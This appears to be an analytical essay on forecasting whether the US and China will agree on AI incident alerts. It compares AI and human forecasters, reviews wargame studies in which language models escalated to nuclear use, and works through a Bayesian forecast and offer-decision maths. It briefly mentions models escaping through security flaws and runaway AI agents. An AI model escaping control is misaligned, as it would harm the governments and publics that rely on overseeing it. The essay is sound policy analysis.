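An AI forecaster is usually an ordinary language model inside a program that makes it search for news, write several forecasts and combine them. Metaculus has compared such bots with teams of its professional forecasters on questions whose answers nobody yet knew. The professionals led in each of the four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025. Superforecasters also beat the leading language model on ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, with a score of 0.081 against 0.101 in October 2025 (lower is better).

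The gap between AI models and superforecasters was closing quickly. A linear extrapolation of progress on ForecastBench put them level around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. By May 2026, the best ordinary models, without special software around them, were approaching the accuracy of Metaculus's whole crowd.

*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an essay from July 2026, judges that the best bots and the best people had become too close to tell apart, with bots perhaps slightly ahead in finance and people slightly ahead in everything else. In the spring Metaculus Cup, a contest of about fifty questions, humans came first and second, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. Partway through the summer contest, that bot had dropped to 40th. Two of the spring's ten best humans were still in the top ten, and so were two bots. With so few questions, luck could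 account for much of this. The models have kept improving since July, so by December the best bots have probably caught up on ordinary short-term questions and may have passed the professionals.

Some companies made this claim earlier, on weaker evidence. They tested their systems on events that had already happened, so the model may have learned the answer in training or found it in a search result with the wrong date. Tests on diplomatic history have the same problem. Every leading model has learned in training how the zero option ended, and would probably recognise the case even if the names were changed.

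Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted in the essay, predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of what happens is random and good forecasters are already near the limit of what can be predicted. The essay's author generally disagrees with them but found no decisive answer to this argument, and expects the next year or two to settle it. Even if Kapoor and Narayanan are wrong about elections, they could be right about decisions that depend on one leader's mood at a summit.

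There is much less evidence about how well AI forecasters predict long-range and unusual events. The essay's author asked two of them for the probability of a US-China treaty to slow AI down, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres, and got 1% and 2.2%. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both systems probably rely on similar models and draw on the same websites. The author rejected the low numbers, partly because the question was unlike anything the bots had been tested on, and admitted that rejecting them looked bad in an essay about trusting AI forecasters.

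For a foreign ministry, the speed and low cost of AI forecasts may matter more than a small difference in accuracy. One of the essay's forecasts took five minutes and cost $8, while a team of human superforecasters would take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. An official could ask about fifty versions of an offer in a morning, changing the terms, the timing or who announces it. Nobody has shown that bots respond correctly to such changes, but comparing the forecasts can expose mistakes that a single forecast would hide, such as a bot giving a stricter offer a higher chance of acceptance than a looser one.

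Forecasters can also use AI as an assistant. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) gave language models to some of 991 forecasters and found that this improved accuracy by roughly a quarter. The models they used were much weaker than current ones.

### Language models playing governments

Researchers can have several models act out the governments instead of asking one model for a probability. This would remove the main practical obstacle to role-play, finding enough suitable people, since a hundred groups of models could negotiate overnight. But the exercise only helps if the models behave like the governments they play.

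In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models play against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers in a crisis. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the 21 games, and no model ever chose to give in. Real nuclear powers have been through several dangerous crises since 1945 without using nuclear weapons. The comparison isn't exact, because the games were invented and may have been more desperate than real crises, but anyone who used these models to predict whether a rival would back down would have got a very pessimistic answer.

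*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Benjamin Jensen and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 400 scenarios involving escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Some models gave much more aggressive advice than others. The models also tended to recommend less escalation for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. If a model accepts more offers when playing China than when playing the United States, the difference may come from its training and have nothing to do with Chinese policy.

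The most useful comparison with people is an earlier study, *Human vs. Machine* (2024). Max Lamparth and colleagues gave 214 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China and had language models simulate the same teams. Overall the answers were fairly similar, but the models chose some individual actions at quite different rates. The models also behaved much the same whether the researchers described the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. That is a serious defect for forecasting, where players are given roles because a security minister and a diplomat want different things.

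None of these three studies checked the models' choices against a decision that a real government later made. Even the comparison with human experts shows only whether models resemble people playing a game. Green's sessions with students were checked against real decisions, but their success may not carry over to language models.

A proper test would be fairly cheap to run. Researchers could collect offers that governments answered after the models' training ended, give the models only what was public before each answer, and have them choose from a fixed list of possible answers. They could then compare the models' choices with the governments' actual answers and with a simple base rate. The AI incident channel of September 2026 could be one case, but the test would need dozens more.

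### Using the results for a single decision

The question drafted earlier, on whether both governments will commit to notifying each other of an AI incident, closes at the end of June 2027. That is less than seven months away, well within the time range of the IARPA tournament's questions, so its results are reasonable evidence that several trained people sharing their reasons will forecast better than one person working alone. They are poor evidence about forecasts of a treaty in 2030. Tetlock's earlier study covered periods closer to that, and its experts struggled to predict changes of policy.

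His study of proliferation gives some support for including a specialist on the Chinese government in the group. The survey of nuclear risk and the Carnegie workshops can't improve the group's forecast, but they are a good reason to ask each member for an estimate before anyone announces theirs, so that the average doesn't hide a disagreement. An AI forecaster is worth adding as one more member. A simulated summit between language models is worth reading for ideas the group has missed, but it shouldn't count as a forecast until someone has tested the method.

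A single outcome is also very weak evidence of who forecast well, so an official who drops an analyst after one surprise may be dropping the better forecaster.

Tournament forecasters mostly work from public information about events they can't influence, while a government preparing an offer can change the terms and sound out the other side. On 20 September 2026, superforecasters reading the news wouldn't have known what He Lifeng had told Bessent that weekend. Someone who had heard the conversation might have forecast China's answer better than they could, even without forecasting training.

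## A worked forecast, and its use in deciding whether to make an offer

Few forecasters will hear what Bessent and He Lifeng say to each other, so most have to work from public evidence. The question here is whether, by 31 December 2027, the United States and China will each publish matching text that commits them to alert each other to AI incidents and defines what counts as one. The steps below give a probability of about 19%, with a plausible range of 9% to 30%.

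As in the question drafted earlier, interviews don't count, and the two official texts must name the same type of incident. The earlier question closes six months sooner, so its probability shouldn't be higher than this one's.

The two governments have already agreed to set up a channel, but they haven't defined what counts as an incident. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that no public statement specified the channel's staffing, the incidents it would cover or the steps to take after an alert. By 5 December, neither government had announced whether the channel was working, according to Hà Nội Mới's *MI6 đề xuất lập đường dây nóng về AI với Trung Quốc*.

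A definition of "serious incident" will be hard to write. Bessent has said that either government should be able to quickly report a serious incident involving its own models. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, retells a CNN report about American military analysts who used a chatbot that spring to study a Chinese cargo ship. The chatbot falsely reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. American aircraft had already taken off when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. Under Bessent's wording, Washington might have had to tell Beijing that it had nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake. American officials may well prefer a definition that excludes such cases.

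### Counting past hotlines and alert agreements

The closest reference class is earlier hotlines and alert agreements between the United States and either the Soviet Union or China. Each case in the table starts when the two governments announced a plan, or at the nearest equivalent event, and ends when they signed or published terms.

| Arrangement | Starting point | Terms | Months | Do the terms say what to report? |
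|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet hotline | Moscow accepts the idea, April 1963 | June 1963 | 3 | No |
| US-Soviet nuclear accidents | Arms talks open, November 1969 | September 1971 | 22 | Yes |
| US-Soviet incidents at sea | Moscow accepts talks, November 1970 | May 1972 | 18 | Yes |
| US-Soviet nuclear risk reduction centres | Summit, November 1985 | September 1987 | 22 | Yes |
| US-Soviet missile launches | Risk centres agreed, September 1987 | May 1988 | 8 | Yes |
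| US-China maritime safety talks | Summit, October 1997 | January 1998 | 3 | No |
| US-China presidential hotline | Summit, October 1997 | April 1998 | 6 | No |
| US-China defence hotline | Announcement, November 2007 | February 2008 | 4 | No |
| US-China military activities | Xi's proposal, June 2013 | November 2014 | 17 | Yes, for planned activities |
| US-China military crises | Deal on military activities, November 2014 | September 2015 | 10 | Arguably |
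| US-China cybercrime hotline | Summit, September 2015 | No public terms | None | No |

Rivals can set up a phone line in three to six months if they don't have to agree on when to use it. Agreements on what to report took 17 to 22 months when the governments started from nothing, and 8 to 10 months when they added to an existing arrangement.

The deadline for the AI question falls 15 months after the September announcement. Two of the eleven cases (18%) produced a definition that quickly, and both built on an existing arrangement. The AI channel may not be working yet, so a stricter forecaster would exclude those two cases, which leaves none out of nine.

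With so few cases, forecasters often add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so that a record with no successes doesn't produce a forecast of 0%. Two successes in eleven cases then become 3/13, or 23%, and none in nine becomes 1/11, or 9%. A starting probability of 15% is a reasonable compromise between the two.

The estimate may be slightly too high. The table leaves out plans that failed, such as the joint missile-warning centre that the United States and Russia agreed in 2000 to build in Moscow but never opened. A missile launch or a collision at sea is also much easier to recognise than an AI incident. The Straits Times quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, asking whether "incident" would cover a stolen model, a computer intrusion that used AI, or a market crash.

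### Adjusting for news since September

We can use Bayes' rule to adjust the 15% for evidence that has appeared since the announcement. We shouldn't count the September agreement again, because the cases in the table also began with some kind of public step. The percentages below are illustrative guesses.

| Evidence | If they will publish | If they won't | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bessent describes prompt reports of serious incidents | 65% | 50% | 1.3 |
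| The Shenzhen summit and military talks go ahead despite new chip limits | 91% | 70% | 1.3 |
| No definition, staffing or account of a November session | 72% | 90% | 0.8 |
| A Chinese commentator describes a dispute over the threshold | 42% | 60% | 0.7 |
| New complaints about hacking and chips | 81% | 90% | 0.9 |

The military talks are a modestly good sign. Officials from the two defence departments met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, and their navies held safety talks in Shanghai during the week of the Shenzhen summit, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai*. Beijing suspended the naval meetings from August 2022 to April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. A government preparing to let the AI channel lapse might have let these talks lapse too, but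 it could also have continued them for purely military reasons.

The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two governments had set their next AI dialogue for 27 November, but neither appears to have published an account of it. That is a mildly bad sign, though governments sometimes publish late. For example, on 25 September, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported that Trump and Xi had finished their summit without a formal AI agreement, and the White House announced the incident channel that same night.

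If the dispute over the threshold were real, it would matter most. One commentator, writing in Huxiu, says the two sides disagree about who decides that an incident is a serious threat to national security, and that Beijing doesn't want Washington to decide alone. No official has confirmed this. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that an agreed way of classifying incidents would help in the early stages of a crisis, so at least some Chinese experts want a definition.

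The complaints are close to routine. On 5 December, RMF24's *„NYT”: Hakerzy powiązani z Chinami użyli AI w atakach na systemy USA* relayed a report that hackers linked to China had used an AI tool to attack American systems. China's embassy in Washington said China opposes hacking, and called for international cooperation on rules for AI.

The five ratios multiply to 0.85, which lowers the forecast from 15% to 13%. This probably counts some of the bad news twice, because two governments that disagree about the threshold have nothing to publish. Treating their silence and their dispute as one piece of evidence, with a ratio of 0.7, would make the forecast 16%.

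### Adding structured analogies

Nobody appears to have run a structured-analogies exercise on this question, so the panel of ten experts here is invented.

| Most similar case | Experts choosing it | Definition within 15 months? |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 convention on notice of nuclear accidents | 3 | Yes, 5 months after Chernobyl |
| US-China cybercrime hotline | 3 | No |
| US-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents | 2 | No, it took 22 months |
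| US-China notices of military activities | 2 | No, it took 17 months |

The panel's forecast is 30%, but all three Yes votes are based on one case, in which governments moved so fast because of the Chernobyl disaster. An expert who picks this case is partly forecasting that AI will cause a similar shock before the end of 2027. That could happen, but the expert should state that assumption.

A simple average of 13% and 30% is about 22%. Because the panel is invented and relies heavily on Chernobyl, this forecast gives the 13% twice the weight of the panel's 30%, for a result of 19%. Someone who doesn't want to rely on an invented panel can stay near 13%.

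The low end of the range uses the 9% base rate and a panel in which only one expert's case points to Yes. The high end uses the 23% base rate and a panel in which five experts' cases point to Yes. After the same adjustments, the forecasts are 9% and 30%. The range shows how much the forecast can change under reasonable choices, but those choices could all be wrong in the same direction.

### Changing two inputs

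The base rate and the ratio for the threshold dispute are the most debatable inputs. A ratio of 1 would mean the commentator's report isn't evidence either way, and 0.3 might be right if officials on both sides confirmed they were stuck. The panel stays at 30% throughout.

| Ratio for the dispute | Base rate 9% | Base rate 15% | Base rate 23% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12% | 14% | 17% |
| 0.7 | 15% | 19% | 24% |
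| 1 | 17% | 22% | 28% |

All nine results are below 30%, so none of these changes would make a published definition likely by the deadline.

Moving the deadline to the end of 2028 matters much more. By then, 27 months will have passed since the announcement, and six of the eleven past cases had some definition within that time. The same calculation then gives about 50% before adding the panel, compared with 13% for 2027. Leaving out the two most doubtful definitions, from 2014 and 2015, lowers it to about 35%. Both figures are rough because the news since September would need new ratios for a later deadline. But judging by past negotiations, the governments are more likely to publish a definition in 2028 than in 2027.

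### Verified limits on AI training

The same method gives a far lower number for verified limits on AI training by the end of 2027. The United States and China have had diplomatic relations since 1979, and in those 47 years they have never signed a bilateral agreement that lets either inspect the other's weapons. Adding one imaginary success and one failure gives 1/49, or about 2% a year. (Both countries joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which provides for international inspections. Counting it would double the figure.)

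Recent evidence lowers the forecast. Trump has repeatedly spoken against restraining AI, and Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Several of the inspection methods still need research. If we assign this evidence an illustrative combined ratio of 0.25, the forecast falls to about 0.5%.

A panel of ten experts can't improve on that. Even if none of them could think of a case in which rivals agreed on verified limits within 15 months, adding one success and one failure would give 1/12, or 8%, mainly because the panel is so small. Any forecast from 0.1% to 2% seems defensible.

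### When an offer is worth making

An American official deciding whether to propose a definition needs to know the chance that one will be published if Washington proposes it. The 19% also covers futures in which Washington never does. Suppose there is a 60% chance that Washington proposes a definition, and a 5% chance that one is published if it doesn't, perhaps because Beijing proposes its own. The chance of success after an American proposal is then (0.19 − 0.4 × 0.05)/0.6, or about 28%.

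Let $p$ be the chance that the rival accepts, $B$ the gain if it does, and $C$ the cost if it refuses. The expected result of making the offer is $pB - (1-p)C$, which is positive when

$$p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

Suppose the United States gains 10 from an agreed definition and loses 2 from a refusal. The units are arbitrary because only the ratio matters. The threshold is 2/12, or about 17%, so an offer with a 28% chance of success is worth making. Its expected value is 0.28 × 10 − 0.72 × 2, or about 1.4.

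This assumes that Washington gets nothing if it makes no offer. If there is a chance $q$ that the two governments would reach the same result anyway, the threshold rises to

$$p > \frac{C + qB}{B+C}$$

With $q$ at 5%, the threshold becomes 2.5/12, or 21%. The offer still passes at 28%, but it fails at the low forecast of 9%, which implies only a 12% chance of success after an American proposal. The high forecast of 30% implies a 47% chance, so the offer passes there too.

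An official in that position may do better to reduce the harm from a refusal than to commission another forecast. If American diplomats first raise the idea privately, the loss from a refusal might be 0.5 instead of 2. The threshold would then fall to about 10%, and the offer would be worth making even on the low forecast.

$B$ has to account for the chance that the rival doesn't comply. In Lim and Kok, Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, calls the alert mechanism easily within reach but asks whether the governments will use it effectively. Suppose the mechanism is worth 20 if China uses it properly and −5 if China ignores it, because American officials were relying on it. If there is a 60% chance that China uses it properly, $B$ is 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 5, or 10.

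For verified limits, a 0.5% chance of acceptance justifies an offer only if the benefit of success is about 200 times the harm from a refusal. Someone who thinks that limits could prevent a catastrophe might accept that ratio, but whether to make the offer would then depend on small errors in $p$, since at 2% the required ratio is only about 50.

### What an offer can cost

Officials often worry that cooperation will help the rival build better AI. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares that risk and three others across four areas of technical work.

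| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives the rival a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Testing methods | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

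A common definition of an AI incident falls under shared protocols, the safest group, because governments can write one using what both already know. Exchanging testing methods, as Bessent wants, is riskier because developers can use some of them to improve a model. For example, telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products.

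Joint research on verification is safer than it sounds, as long as the two sides check only facts that both already know. The main danger is that one side could hide a back door in the shared system to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such systems in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. The United States could therefore offer joint research on inspections long before China would accept inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly worked together on methods for verifying nuclear tests.

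These ratings are preliminary judgements, and nobody has measured the risks. They also cover only writing a definition. Sending a real alert is more sensitive, because an American notice that a model had escaped through a security flaw would reveal the flaw to Beijing. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that governments also use standards to favour themselves, although they think Chinese misuse of the process is the exception. The reported dispute over who sets the threshold could easily be about gaining such an advantage.

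Most of these leaks would happen only after the rival accepted, so they should reduce $B$ rather than add to $C$. Anything the offer itself reveals belongs in $C$. For example, if a draft covers AI attacks on banks but not on power stations, Beijing might learn which one worries Washington more.

Delay belongs in $C$ if the government puts off something useful while it waits for an answer. If Washington postpones its own plan for dealing with runaway AI agents by six months, and each month has a 2% chance of a serious incident, the chance of at least one during the delay is about 11% (1 − 0.98^6). Waiting to make the offer carries a similar risk, because the two governments have no agreed way to explain an incident in the meantime. Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, warned on 5 December that governments could mistake a technical failure for a deliberate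 act.

Concessions are the easiest downside of an offer to control. American officials kept chip export controls out of the September talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), and China agreed to the channel within a week. Washington therefore made no concession on chips to get that agreement. It might have to make one to get a more demanding agreement, since Beijing calls the controls "economic coercion", according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*.

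Offering chips might also win less from Beijing than it used to. The Straits Times reported that Bessent told CNBC China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, and KJZZ reported that Trump wants to sell China only "older chips". If Washington does offer chips, it should make delivery depend on Beijing accepting the deal, so that it keeps the chips if Beijing refuses.

### Forecasts that cause the refusal

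In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that fails because its customers believe a rumour that it is failing. He called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. A forecast that a rival will refuse can work the same way.

Suppose officials will propose a definition only if their forecaster puts the chance of success above 21%. If the forecaster says 5%, they make no proposal, and the chance of a published definition is then 5%. If the forecaster says 28%, they make one, which raises the chance to 28%. Over many similar cases, a pessimist who always said 5% and an optimist who always said 28% would both be perfectly calibrated. The pessimist would have the better average Brier score, 0.05 against 0.20, even though the optimist's advice is worth more to the government (about 1.4 against 0.5 in the units used above).

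Expecting a refusal can also make an offer worse. Officials who think the rival will say no may skip the private talks that would have helped, or choose terms for their effect on the public, as Weinberger did with the zero option. If the rival is just as pessimistic, both sides can miss an agreement they wanted, as in Kydd's model.

The usual reply is that a hopeful government is easy to exploit. A rival that knows Washington will keep making offers can hold out for better terms, or drag out the talks while it catches up. It can also accept and then cheat. If the chance that China uses the alert channel properly is 20% instead of 60%, $B$ falls to 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 5, which is zero. The offer would then not be worth making, however likely China was to accept it.

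This reply is stronger for some offers than for others. If China receives American alerts and sends none, the United States can stop sending them after the first serious incident that China hides, provided it finds out. But if the United States stops training its best models while China secretly continues, the United States may not recover its lead. Officials should therefore worry more about self-fulfilling pessimism when an offer carries little risk and can be reversed, and more about exploitation otherwise.

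Forecasters can help by giving two probabilities of cooperation, one if the government makes the offer and one if it doesn't. Officials would then see how much the offer is expected to change the chance of cooperation.

A government could also make a few low-stakes offers that its forecasters rate just below the threshold, to test whether the forecasts are too low. If forecasters gave ten unrelated offers a 10% chance each and the rival accepted three or more, that would be fairly strong evidence that the forecasts were too low, because it would happen only about 7% of the time if the 10% estimates were right.
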